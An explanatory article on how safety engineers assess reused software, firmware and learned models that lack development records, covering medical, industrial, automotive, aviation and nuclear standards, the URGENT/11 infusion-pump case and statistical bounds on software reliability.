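# Systems of unknown provenance in safety-critical design: how reused software, hardware and learned models are assessed without development records

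## What makes a component's origin unknown, and why does it matter for safety?

Software of unknown provenance, or SOUP, is existing software that a manufacturer builds into a new product without adequate records of how its developers specified, wrote and checked it. Safety engineers use the term most often about medical devices, though makers of cars, aircraft and nuclear plants have the same problem. Operating systems, compilers, database engines and networking code can all be SOUP, and a bought-in sensor or chip that runs its own program raises similar questions. According to *SOUP IEC 62304 Compliance Guide for Medical Device Manufacturers* (Chen, 2026), any medical device with software in it almost certainly contains some SOUP.

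A hypothetical hospital infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its maker writes the software that drives the motor and buys three other parts. The first, a networking library, is ready-made code for exchanging messages over a network, and it receives dose settings from the hospital's server. The second, a pressure sensor with its own built-in software (firmware), measures the pressure in the tube so that the pump can sound an alarm when the line blocks. The last is a learned model from another company, which trained it on data instead of programming its behaviour line by line. The model reads the label on the drug bag through a camera, and the pump compares the result with the doctor's order. For these three parts, the pump's maker has no development records, which are the requirements, designs, reviews, test results and change history that show how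 a part was made.

Delivering the right drug at the right rate is a safety-critical function, meaning that its failure can injure or kill, and each bought-in part can affect it. The library could corrupt a setting, a sensor that reads too low would hide a blockage, and a misread label could cause the wrong drug to be given.

### Why engineers want the records

Hardware fails more or less at random as bearings wear and solder joints corrode, and engineers can estimate the failure rates from operating experience and industry databases. Software does not wear out. Its failures come mainly from mistakes in its specification or design, as Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) explain in *Software safety*. Engineers call these mistakes systematic faults because they recur whenever the same conditions recur. If the networking library mishandles one peculiar message, every pump that receives that message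 will mishandle it in the same way, and a backup copy of the library would fail too.

Engineers use integrity levels to grade how much rigour a function needs, based on the risk it has to control. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each SIL corresponds to a range of tolerable failure rates, with separate ranges for functions that work continuously and functions that act only on demand. The car industry has a similar scale called ASIL, and medical-device makers sort software into classes A, B and C by the harm it could contribute to.

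| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Chance of failure each time, use on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

It is hard to show that software meets such a failure-rate target. Statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, according to Habli and colleagues. The most critical aircraft software corresponds to 10⁻⁹ per flying hour, at least 100,000 times lower. Butler and Finelli, in a 1991 paper that Habli and colleagues call a landmark, put the testing time for that rate at a billion hours, or 114,155 years.

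Standards writers instead prescribe a development process, stricter at the higher levels, and accept compliance with it as grounds for confidence in the product. According to *The Use of Formal Methods*, most requirements on software therefore concern the quality of the process, not the properties of the finished program. Development records are the evidence that the process was followed. A buyer of SOUP has neither a measured failure rate nor the records normally used in its place.

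Not everyone accepts development process as a substitute for evidence of failure rates. Redmill, whom Habli and colleagues quote, wrote in 2000 that the processes attached to each SIL rest on value judgements and do not necessarily deliver that SIL, however carefully people follow them. McDermid argued a year later that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates, though he admitted that his assessment was not conclusive. DO-178B, the aircraft software standard, explicitly warns against treating a software level as a failure rate. If the critics are right, missing records are a smaller loss to a buyer than they seem, since the records would have proved less than people assume. The pump's maker would still have to show that the component is safe, using evidence about the component itself.

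Such evidence goes into a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree in safety related applications* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome) summarises the safety case for DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises industry on handling explosive dusts. Its developers had to justify SIL 2, which here meant a chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 that a consultation would give a dangerous result. The program ran on Microsoft Windows and depended on a bought-in C++ compiler and a bought-in Prolog system, all of them SOUP. For each, the safety case set out what could go wrong and what would catch it. Static analysis, acceptance tests and statistical tests guarded against faulty code from the compiler, and the user would notice if Windows crashed or froze. Relying on the user in this way is reasonable for an offline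 adviser, but it would be a poor defence for a pump that could fail halfway through delivering a drug.

### From "uncertain pedigree" to "unknown provenance"

The dust example comes from Adelard, the safety consultancy where Bishop and colleagues worked. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had commissioned a study from them and published it in May 2001. In its title, SOUP stood for "software of uncertain pedigree". By 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was using "unknown pedigree" in its guidance for third-party software whose documentation may be hard to obtain. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2006), replaced "pedigree" with "provenance".

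The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, quotes the standard's definition, under which software can count as SOUP in two ways. The first covers software that already exists, is generally available and was not developed to go into the medical device. The second covers previously developed software for which adequate records of the development process are not available. A popular library with excellent records can therefore still count as SOUP, because it was not developed for a medical device. The lack of records matters more for a safety argument, and it is what most engineers worry about with SOUP.

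An amendment in 2015 added a note that a medical device's software system as a whole cannot be SOUP. The Johner Institute suspects the note was a response to dubious arguments that manufacturers had made to auditors. The FDA dropped the term "SOUP" in its 2023 guidance and now uses "off-the-shelf software", which means a generally available component whose life cycle the device maker cannot claim to control completely. If a commercial vendor supplies the component, it is usually called commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software.

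Those terms describe how a maker obtained the software. SOUP, on the records test, describes what the maker can find out about how it was developed. Purchased software may have adequate records, as when a vendor sells an operating system with its certification records, while software that was never sold may lack them, as with a dosing routine in a firm's archive written by an engineer who left years ago. The Johner Institute gives a manufacturer's own code, developed for a different purpose, as an example of SOUP that is not off the shelf. Under the definition's wording, such code is SOUP only if its records are also inadequate, because in-house code is not generally available. In a 2019 exchange among safety engineers, Olwen Morgan preferred "SOUP" to "COTS" because it highlights the risks a bit more. Spriggs (2019), in *The limits of safe code reuse*, agreed, but liked to read the last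 two letters as "uncertain parentage".

Open-source software and SOUP are overlapping categories. Anyone can read open-source code, and often its bug list, so a buyer can learn far more about it than about a closed commercial product. But source code shows what a program does and seldom what its developers intended. "Legacy" refers to age. *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (The 61508 Association, 2009) describes systems that went into service when the benchmarks may have been weaker than modern standards such as IEC 61508. The owner of a thirty-year-old control system may still have every drawing and test report for it, so a legacy system is not necessarily SOUP. A library downloaded today may be SOUP if its development records are unavailable, even if it is new.

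Code from a language model fits the definition awkwardly. If a model generates a routine for the infusion pump, that routine is neither already developed nor generally available. On the wording of IEC 62304 it is therefore new software, and the pump's maker must apply the same requirements, reviews and tests as for code written by an employee. BioT's *Vibe Coding in Medical Devices*, a vendor's guide, gives the same advice and keeps the SOUP label for packages that the AI tool pulls in from elsewhere. But if a firm keeps no records of the code it generates and reuses that code in a later device, the code becomes SOUP. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared*, a consultancy's guide, calls code that no human has read "Dark Code" and reports that many regulatory consultants think a product built this way cannot get clearance. Buyers also can't count on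 knowing when a library contains AI-generated code. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), a development lead at an aviation crew-planning vendor says that AI now generates 22% of his organisation's production code. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) examined datasets that researchers use to study security flaws and found none that marks its code as human-written or AI-generated in a usable form.

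### Unknown does not mean defective

A component can carry any of these labels and still be excellent. SOUP, for example, describes what the buyer knows about how the code was made. Bishop and colleagues argue that wide use ought to improve a product, because users find and report faults and the developers fix them. They expect high reliability from small programs with a good development process, long field experience, efficient fault reporting and few changes. A major release with new functions introduces new faults and loses most of the benefit of earlier use. A networking library that has run for years in millions of devices may well have fewer faults than anything the pump's maker could write from scratch, but this is hard to show. SOUP also tends to include functions that the buyer never wanted, any of which could interfere with the ones the pump needs.

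### How a component loses its history

Often the development records still exist, but the developers built the component for another purpose, such as use in routers and printers. Even if the buyer could see those records, they would not cover, for example, what happens to a patient when a message arrives four seconds late.

In other cases the records exist but the supplier withholds them, as the vendor of the pump's label-reading model does with its training data and test results. Even complete records would leave much about a learned model unexplained. In still other cases, nobody wrote down the part that matters. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, observed that a designer's intent often survives only as oral history within a project and is steadily lost through staff turnover. Engineers cannot easily recover it from the code. She reported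 that several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference described AI tools that try to do this. The tools largely recovered a program's modules and dependencies, but largely failed to recover the abstractions that had led to them.

Suppliers can also disappear. Interpeak, a private company in Stockholm, made a networking library called IPnet and licensed it widely to firms that sold operating systems for small devices. In March 2006, Wind River, which makes one such operating system, VxWorks, bought Interpeak for $20 million (Boulton, 2006, *Wind River's Mobile Buy a Nod to Devs*). Support for IPnet on other companies' operating systems gradually stopped, but the copies already in use kept running.

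The hardest component to manage is one that sits unnoticed inside another. In the example pump, the purchase order lists a pressure sensor, and the sensor comes with its own firmware. *Product Security Bulletin for Linux Kernel Vulnerability within Wi-Fi Module*, from the large device maker BD, concerns a real infusion pump whose bought-in wireless module contained a flawed version of Linux. The Johner Institute advises makers not to treat firmware inside purchased hardware as SOUP. It argues that a buyer cannot tell which of a part's functions are in software, and so cannot write requirements for that software, and that it is better to manage the risk of the whole part. This is a sensible way to organise the paperwork, but it does not help a maker find out which products contain the firmware when somebody publishes a flaw in it.

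### URGENT/11

In July 2019, the security company Armis (2019) disclosed eleven flaws in the IPnet library and named them URGENT/11. Six were critical, meaning that an attacker could run their own code on a device over the network without any action by a user. Armis's figure of two billion, which is often quoted, covers all devices running VxWorks, not just those with the flaws. Armis also cited 200 million, but Electronic Specifier's *Urgent/11 further boosts VxWorks security*, which gives Wind River's side, disputes that figure as unconfirmed and probably too high.

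Armis had studied only VxWorks when its monitoring software raised an alert in a hospital about a set of BD's Alaris infusion pumps. The hospital asked BD, which replied that it did not believe the pumps were affected because they did not run VxWorks. The pumps did run a different operating system, ENEA's OSE, but OSE also included IPnet. At the Def Con hacker conference, the researchers crashed the pump's network code in about half an hour, with help from BD's own security staff. Armis' *URGENT/11 Affects Additional RTOSs Highlights Risks on Medical Devices* (2019) explains how people lost track of where IPnet was used. Interpeak and its resellers had usually sold it under a perpetual licence, as a single delivery of code with few or no updates, and nobody can now trace all the buyers.

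In October 2019 the FDA warned hospitals, patients and manufacturers that an attacker might be able to take control of a device or stop it working. It had received no reports of harm, but the makers of some products, including an imaging system, an infusion pump and an anaesthesia machine, had already notified customers. BD's *Interpeak IPNET TCP IP stack vulnerability* (2019) reported that an attack could lock the pump's keypad and set off an alarm, but that the infusion would continue. An attacker could also in theory change a patient's therapy, though BD's engineers had been unable to reproduce this. BD was judging its own product, but its assessment is consistent with the absence of any reported attack. The library's vendor had no fix, so customers had only advice about firewalls until BD announced corrected pump software in August 2022, nearly three years later. Fixes were also slow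 to reach industrial devices. Armis, which sells tools for finding such devices, put the unpatched share at 97% in December 2020, well over a year after the disclosure.

Lost records left device makers unable to tell that the warning applied to them, but it would be wrong to blame the flaws themselves on those losses. Armis confirmed only three of the eleven flaws in versions of IPnet from before the 2006 sale. The other eight seem to have been introduced later, under an owner that had the source code and could have kept its history.

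Some manufacturers may still not know whether their products contain IPnet. The FDA listed six operating systems, including Microsoft's ThreadX. Microsoft later told the US cybersecurity agency CISA that it had never released ThreadX with IPnet, but that some hardware makers could have combined the two on their own. CISA's *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update E)* also records that the body behind ITRON, another listed system, publishes only a specification and lets implementers choose the networking code, and that the company behind a third had not replied. Wind River stated that its editions for safety certification, including VxWorks 653, were unaffected, but CISA's list of affected products includes a version of VxWorks 653. After further flaws were found in IPnet, BD's *Third party vulnerability WRECK* named a second BD product that uses the library, a laboratory workstation missing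 from the URGENT/11 bulletin. In September 2024, five years after its first notice, CISA added another manufacturer to its advisory.

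## What do safety standards ask for when the records are missing?

The main software safety standards all allow SOUP and let manufacturers offer other evidence in place of the missing records, but the amount required varies widely. A medical-device maker can meet IEC 62304's specific rules on SOUP with a few pages about each component, while a nuclear operator may have to reconstruct a component's specification from its code.

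The table below covers five sectors. ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, and DO-178C replaced DO-178B as the aircraft software standard in 2011. Several of these documents allow a proven-in-use argument, in which the evidence that a component is fit is that it has run long enough in similar conditions with few or no failures.

| Sector and document | Term used | Evidence accepted in place of records | Extra demands at higher integrity levels |
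|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices: IEC 62304 | SOUP | Exact identity, stated requirements, a check of published faults, control of changes | Requirements and fault checks start at class B; class C adds separation between software items |
| Industry: IEC 61508-3 | Pre-existing software element | Proven in use, or a specification, design and review rebuilt afterwards | Proven in use stops at SIL 2 under the 2016 rules; assessors must be more independent |
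| Cars: ISO 26262-8, ISO/PAS 8926 | Software component; pre-existing software architectural element | Qualification against a specification, or proven in use | Longer service without incidents; at ASIL D, a measure of how much code the tests ran |
| Aircraft: DO-178C | Previously developed software | Older records, reverse-engineered records, service history | 26 objectives at level D, rising to 71 at level A |
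| Nuclear plant: regulators' common position | Pre-existing software | The same analysis of the product as for new software, with operating experience in support | Full rules for the most critical systems, relaxations below |

### Medical devices

If the pump's maker wants to use the networking library, IEC 62304 requires it to record the library's name, supplier and exact version. The maker must also write down what the pump needs from the library, for instance that every dose setting arrives complete within two seconds or the library reports an error, and the processor, memory and operating system that the library needs. If the risk analysis finds that a failure of the library could contribute to a hazard, the maker must read the supplier's published list of known faults for that version and work out whether any could lead to harm. The maker's maintenance plan must also cover how to decide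 on patches and upgrades, and what to do when the supplier discontinues the library.

With this approach, the maker doesn't have to discover what the library's developers intended, only whether the library does what the pump needs. But these steps don't require evidence of how the developers worked or how the library has performed elsewhere, so the assessment depends mostly on the maker's own tests of the assembled software. A maker can also easily pass the check of published faults without learning whether the library has any, because the supplier may publish no list, or the maker may not know that its operating system contains IPnet and so not look for IPnet's faults.

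Class A software, which cannot contribute to unacceptable harm, is exempt from both the written requirements and the fault check. For class C software, whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the maker must also identify any separation between software items that it relies on to control a risk. The software that sets the pump's dose would normally be class C.

IEC's 2015 amendment added rules for "legacy software", meaning a manufacturer's own medical software that predates the current version of the standard. The manufacturer reviews reports from the field, compares its surviving documents with the current requirements, fills the gaps that matter for risk, and records why continued use is justified.

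A second edition of IEC 62304 is being drafted, but sources disagree about when it will be published. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a change from three classes to two levels, in which Level I replaces class A and Level II replaces classes B and C. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, an engineering firm's blog, expects the final-draft phase to start in May 2026 and publication to follow as early as late 2026. The Johner Institute expects another committee draft first, no final draft before 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. The later date looks more likely because IEC's own forecast, as quoted by the institute, was October 2028. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in late October, still describes the text as a draft that cannot be used to claim conformity.

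### Industry: three routes through IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508's software part gives a maker three ways to justify existing software. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2015), sets out the evidence for each.

Route 1 is for software whose developers followed the standard from the start. Such software has development records, so it isn't SOUP in the sense used here. However, its certificate covers only a particular release on particular hardware, and may exclude some of the code shipped with it. A pump maker that buys a certified operating system, for example, could find that the networking library included with it isn't certified.

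Under Route 2, known as proven in use, the supplier needs a complete version history, an auditable count of the copies in service and a database of reported faults. Bulk sales of untraceable licences don't count, because nobody can show that anyone ran the copies. Users also fail to report many faults, so the supplier has to justify an estimate of the true fault rate and show that the density of faults is falling. IPnet would have had trouble meeting these requirements because its sellers lost track of who had bought it.

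For the conditions of Route 2, the 2010 text referred to another part of the standard, which covers complete systems and excludes software. To fill this gap, IEC issued a technical specification, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), with conditions that few general-purpose components could meet. The maker must document every combination of inputs, order of execution and timing that the new use will involve. It must then show that these combinations occurred in the earlier use with the same relative frequency, on hardware with an identical processor, memory, clock and bus behaviour. A component that meets these conditions can still support only SIL 1 or SIL 2. According to one of the notes, identical inputs may still produce different behaviour, because software can carry hidden internal states from one run to the next.

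Under these criteria, ten years of service in routers would provide little support for using the library in the pump, because the pump has a different processor and receives a few dose settings an hour instead of constant web traffic.

Route 3 is for software that lacks the operating hours for Route 2. The maker fully specifies what the component must do in its new role, as rigorously as for new software. It obtains or reconstructs a design specification, then reviews and tests all parts of the code. It also identifies every credible way the component could fail and adds protection against each. Functions that the system doesn't need must not interfere with the ones it does. The maker can remove, disable or isolate the unneeded functions, or show by extensive testing that they don't interfere.

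In effect, Route 3 means creating the missing records after development. It also requires the source code, so a maker could not use it for a closed library without the supplier's help.

The 61508 Association allows makers to combine routes. A maker could treat an old release with a good field history as proven in use, assess the changes since then under Route 3, and develop all future versions to the standard. This is probably the most practical option for an old library whose supplier is still active.

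Whichever route the maker takes, the component needs a safety manual that tells engineers how to configure it and lists the assumptions behind its justification and any unresolved problems. The guide rules out safety-related use of the component if no evidence supports the assessment. Scrutiny increases with the safety integrity level (SIL). An independent person can assess SIL 1 software, but SIL 2 calls for an independent department, and SIL 3 and SIL 4 call for a separate organisation. Tests based on an engineer's judgement may be rigorous enough at SIL 1 and SIL 2. SIL 3 calls for objective criteria where available, such as how much of the code the tests covered.

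On 13 November 2026, IEC (2026) closed the vote on the text of a third edition, which brings the 2016 conditions into the standard itself and extends them to systematic capability 3 and 4. Systematic capability is a grade of confidence that a component is free of relevant systematic faults, and a function at SIL 3 or SIL 4 needs the matching grade. The third edition would therefore remove the SIL 2 ceiling. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

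### Cars and aircraft

Part 8 of ISO 26262 offers car makers two options. The first, qualification, requires a specification of the component, evidence that it meets that specification both in normal operation and when something fails, and evidence that its developers followed a recognised standard. The last requirement is difficult for SOUP to meet because it calls for the missing development records. The second option is a proven-in-use argument. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, considers this argument more valid for cars than for most safety-critical products because manufacturers build so many of them. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 365 million hours in a year. But this volume only helps if the component has already been used in cars, rather than in other products such as office printers.

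Neither option suited large pieces of existing software from outside the industry well. In 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8926, a specification for using existing software elements that were not developed to ISO 26262.

In aviation, "previously developed software" is a broader category than SOUP. It includes fully documented software that a manufacturer moves to a new aircraft or compiles with a new tool. Under DO-178C, if the records are inadequate, the applicant compares them with the objectives for the required software level and fills the gaps, if necessary by reverse engineering the design and requirements from the code. The applicant can also claim credit for service history, but has to describe the plan to the certifying authority in advance. The authority will look at how similar the earlier use was, how stable the software has been, and whether the problem reporting system would have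 caught the relevant failures.

### Nuclear plant

*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, is the strictest of these documents. The task force began as a European project, and its eleven members now include organisations from Canada, South Korea and China. The members agreed unanimously on the common positions, and the full set applies to the most critical systems in a plant, such as those that shut down a reactor.

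For these systems, pre-existing software has to go through the same analysis and review of the finished product as new software. If the specification is missing, someone must reconstruct it by reverse engineering. The licensee also has to show that nothing can reach the component, even by accident, except through its identified interfaces. The licensee must check that unused functions cannot disturb the ones in use, and that leaving a function unused does no harm, since it might have provided useful diagnostics.

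The software must still have been developed using good engineering practice, and enough information must exist to evaluate how its developers worked. The task force calls operating experience "helpful" but "not sufficient", so a component with no development history would be hard to qualify, however well it had performed.

The regulators have become less optimistic about reuse. The 2015 edition of *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* suggested that properly justified reuse could increase confidence in a system and reduce the effort of assessing it. The 2026 edition warns that the case for existing software will often be harder to make than the case for new software. The rule on field experience, however, has become more flexible. In 2015 the earlier use had to have an "identical" operational profile, meaning the same mix of inputs and conditions. Now the licensee may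 rely on experience from a different profile if it accounts for the differences. This is more realistic, because two plants rarely use a component in exactly the same way, but it leaves more to the regulator's judgement.

### The 2001 method

The standards list acceptable kinds of evidence but give less guidance on how to combine them. The British study from 2001 tried to supply a method in two reports, one on the evidence a buyer is likely to find and one on building that evidence into a safety case under IEC 61508. According to Adelard's *Reports*, the Health and Safety Executive offered the two reports as an illustration of a principled approach, and they express their authors' opinions, not necessarily the Executive's policy.

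Bishop and colleagues divide the work into five stages, each of which adds to the same safety case:

1. The preliminary justification sets out what the system must do to be safe, before anyone chooses the technology. For the pump, this includes delivering the set rate and sounding an alarm when the line blocks.
2. The architectural justification compares possible designs, including the dangerous failures that SOUP could cause in each. One of the options is to use no SOUP at all.
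3. The implementation justification checks whether the finished system matches the design and whether the planned tests and analyses gave the expected results. If they didn't, the maker may have to find more evidence or restrict how people use the product.
4. The installation justification covers the equipment on site, the training of its users and the arrangements for reporting faults. A buyer often can't repair SOUP, so it may need to justify a workaround instead.
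5. The operational justification tests the earlier assumptions against experience in service, including other users' reports about the same component.

Most decisions about SOUP belong in the second stage. For each design, engineers list the ways the SOUP could fail dangerously, then either build in protection that limits the damage or gather evidence that the failure is unlikely enough to need no protection. They consider the cost of both options, including the cost of keeping the evidence up to date for as long as the product is in service. Bishop and colleagues warn that extra testing and analysis can make SOUP more expensive than a component built to the relevant standard.

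To avoid repeating that work, they recommend an evidence profile for each component, a summary that the maker can reuse across products. It covers test results, analysis of the code or its development, field experience and any certificates from outside assessors. It also records the component's size, stability and time in use, which are used to estimate its worst-case reliability. The profile of the pump's library might contain a good set of tests and ten years of fault reports but no design analysis, so an engineer could see at once which claims the library can support.

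The profile also separates black-box evidence, which comes from outward behaviour such as test results and field history, from white-box evidence, which comes from internals such as source code. Bishop and colleagues think black-box evidence will often be enough. The need for white-box evidence grows with the integrity level, and at the higher levels an assessor may insist on analysing the source code. The evidence needed therefore depends partly on the design. If independent circuitry stops the pump whenever the flow exceeds a limit, a corrupted dose setting is less dangerous, and the maker may be able to justify using the library without examining its internals.

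The last element is managing upgrades over the long term. A firm should standardise on a small number of components and suppliers, obtain their fault histories, share reports of problems between its teams, and try new versions in less critical products first. Each product that works well then adds to the evidence for the next.

Trying new versions slowly conflicts with security, because a known flaw may need a patch within days. URGENT/11 is an example. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software tells licensees to watch for conflicts between security patches and safety, but a general rule for resolving them would be hard to write. A firm that has kept its evidence profile current can at least repeat the relevant tests quickly.

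### DUST-EXPERT, step by step

In the DUST-EXPERT case, the developers began with six claims. The program had to calculate correctly, give accurate results, resist tampering, be easy to modify safely, avoid failures that nobody would notice, and make user errors difficult. They left out response time because the program only gave advice. They designed their statistical tests to demonstrate the stricter end of the SIL 2 range, 1 dangerous result in 1,000 consultations.

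They then listed the SOUP, including the tools that they used to build and test the program.

| SOUP | What it did | Dangerous failure | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFAD toolbox | Helped write a mathematical specification and generate test data | Specification misses a requirement | Acceptance tests, trial runs of the specification, proofs of safety properties |
| | | Wrong expected answers for the tests | Low chance of a matching fault in the program |
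| | | Missed type errors | Checks on the Prolog code |
| Prolog system | Ran the expert rules | Faulty code | Static analysis, acceptance tests, statistical tests |
| C++ compiler | Built the user interface | Faulty code, or untested code that nobody notices | Static analysis, acceptance tests, statistical tests |
| Microsoft Visual Test | Automated tests of the interface | Misses failures during testing | Manual tests on the Windows 3.1 version, tests by the Health and Safety Executive |
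| Prolog checking tools | Looked for faults in the rules | Miss some faults | Acceptance tests, statistical tests |
| Prolog coverage tool | Showed which code the tests had run | Misses untested code | Acceptance tests, statistical tests |
| Microsoft Windows | Displayed results and handled files | Fails to display or read data | User notices a crash or freeze |

For most of these products, the evidence was mainly a large number of users and a supplier with a good track record. Only the Prolog system and the C++ compiler had fault histories. The safety case therefore relied much more on catching the SOUP's errors than on its quality.

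Acceptance tests protect against failures in five of the seven products and statistical tests in four, so a flaw in the tests would weaken the defences for several products at once. The test data came from the mathematical specification, which the developers wrote with the IFAD toolbox. If the toolbox gave a wrong expected answer, a test would pass only if the program made a matching mistake, which the developers judged unlikely. This argument is reasonable for a bug in the toolbox but much weaker for a mistake in the specification, because the program and the expected answers would both contain it. The proofs and the acceptance tests had to catch mistakes of that kind.

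The defence for Windows covers only failures that a user can see, so it does not cover silently corrupted data. The program had a separate protection against some of this corruption: it displayed users' inputs back to them so that they could spot a corrupted value. It also calculated with ranges instead of single numbers, which exposed calculations that were becoming unstable. When the operating system or compiler changed, the developers had to update the safety case and show new results from the statistical tests.

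### Can a process stand in for a failure rate?

The DUST-EXPERT case also included evidence that the developers had followed a SIL 2 process, although critics such as Redmill and McDermid have questioned what such evidence proves. Much of what the standards accept in place of records is open to the same objection, because a maker that takes Route 3 reconstructs specifications and reviews that may be of little use in predicting how often the component will fail.

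In a draft of the third edition of its standard, IEC (2025) conceded that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, and that its requirements for avoiding them rest on industrial experience and judgement. The standard still lets a maker that has met all the requirements treat the target failure rate as achieved.

Habli and colleagues explain that this step is weak because a failure rate describes chance in the world, such as how often a pump will receive the message that triggers a fault, while process evidence concerns the limits of what engineers know about the software. A careful review may leave them better informed, but no number of reviews can establish a rate of one failure in ten million hours. In Shooman's 1996 case studies, operating data suggested that some software had failed even less often, which defenders of the standards could cite as support.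 But those data became available only after the software had been certified and released, and low failure rates alone do not show whether the process was responsible.

Habli and colleagues would keep process evidence, but use it to show that other evidence can be trusted. A test report is more credible if the testers used the right version of the software and recorded every failure. They also want an explicit argument from the evidence to each safety function. The pump's maker would argue that a corrupted dose setting cannot reach the motor because the pump's own software checks every setting, and would support this with tests of that check. Records of the testing process would then show why an assessor should believe the results. A claim that the library's supplier followed a good process would not be enough.

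The nuclear regulators have changed their view in a similar way. In 2015 they described evidence about the product, the development process and staff competence as three "independent" types. By 2026 they called them "related", which is more accurate because careless testers can make a bad product look good.

This reply makes the evidence more relevant but does not turn it into a failure rate, so somebody still has to judge whether the argument is strong enough for the integrity level. DUST-EXPERT largely avoided this difficulty because its target was modest enough to test directly. The product-based approach does have a practical advantage for SOUP, because the pump's maker can control how it tests the library and keep good records of the tests, even though it cannot find out how the library's developers worked.

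## Can years of use or failure-free testing replace the records?

A long run without failures can make up for missing records when the reliability target is modest and the component ran in conditions very close to those of its new use. The strictest targets would require a run too long to be practical.

### How long is long enough?

Suppose the pump's networking library fails r times per hour on average. Its faults are systematic, but nobody knows when an input will trigger one, so engineers can treat the failures as random events. If the rate stays constant, the chance that the library runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718.

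A clean run lets a tester rule out high failure rates, because a library that failed often would probably have failed during the test. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, the tester needs a run so long that a library with rate r would have only a 1 − C chance of surviving it:

e^(−rt) = 1 − C, which gives t = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, so the tester needs 4.6/r hours without a failure. The table gives the results for pumps that run day and night.

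| Claimed limit, failures per hour | Hours without failure, 99% confidence | Time with one pump | Time with 1,000 pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 4.6 million | 525 years | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 46 million | 5,250 years | 5 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (critical aircraft software) | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

Settling for 95% confidence reduces the 4.6 to 3, which saves only about a third of the time.

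Some functions act only on demand, such as the alarm that sounds when the tube blocks. If each demand has a chance p of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the chance of failure is below p, the tester needs n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) successes in a row. For a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, the alarm must work 4,603 times in a row.

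### When developers have fixed faults along the way

A library with a long history has usually failed many times, and its developers have fixed some of the faults, so the rule for failure-free runs doesn't apply. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how unreliable such software could still be in the worst case.

Their argument starts with a single fault that causes x failures per hour on average. Developers remove it as soon as it causes its first failure. After t hours of use, the chance that the fault is still there is e^(−xt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is x·e^(−xt). If x is large, somebody has almost certainly found the fault already. If x is tiny, the fault probably remains but hardly ever causes a failure. The worst fault lies somewhere between, at the value of x where the slope of x·e^(−xt)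 is zero:

e^(−xt)·(1 − xt) = 0, which gives x = 1/t

At that value the contribution is 1/(e·t), and no fault can contribute more, whatever its rate. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e·t), and its mean time to failure is at least e·t/N. If the software typically fails d times before developers manage to fix a fault, the bound becomes:

mean time to failure ≥ e·t / (N·d)

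If a library began with 100 faults, has been used for 1,000,000 hours, and had each fault fixed at its first failure, its mean time to failure is at least 27,000 hours, or about three years. This guarantees only a failure rate below 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which isn't low enough even for SIL 1. If the supplier then releases an upgrade with 10 new faults, and users have run it for 1,000 hours, the new faults dominate and the bound drops to about 270 hours, or 11 days. In their work on SOUP, Bishop and colleagues concluded that a product that keeps gaining functions may not become more reliable overall, and may even become less reliable.

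Bishop and Bloomfield checked the bound against programs from an earlier experiment that contained 31 known faults. Most of the times between failures were longer than the bound, as predicted. They estimated that for most realistic systems the bound is too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic version by assuming that the faults' failure rates follow a log-normal distribution.

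For SOUP, the weakest input is N, the number of faults. Engineers can estimate it from a program's size, but the buyer of a closed library may not know its size, let alone how carefully its developers worked. The value of d is also uncertain, because users who restart a frozen router without reporting it give the developers nothing to fix. Hours of use count only for the parts of the program that people used. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that software entering a new mode of operation has effectively no usage time in that mode, which is another reason to discount the library's years in routers.

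### Why testing cannot reach the highest levels

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that the program survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer can give the program only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An even chance of surviving another billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of observation.

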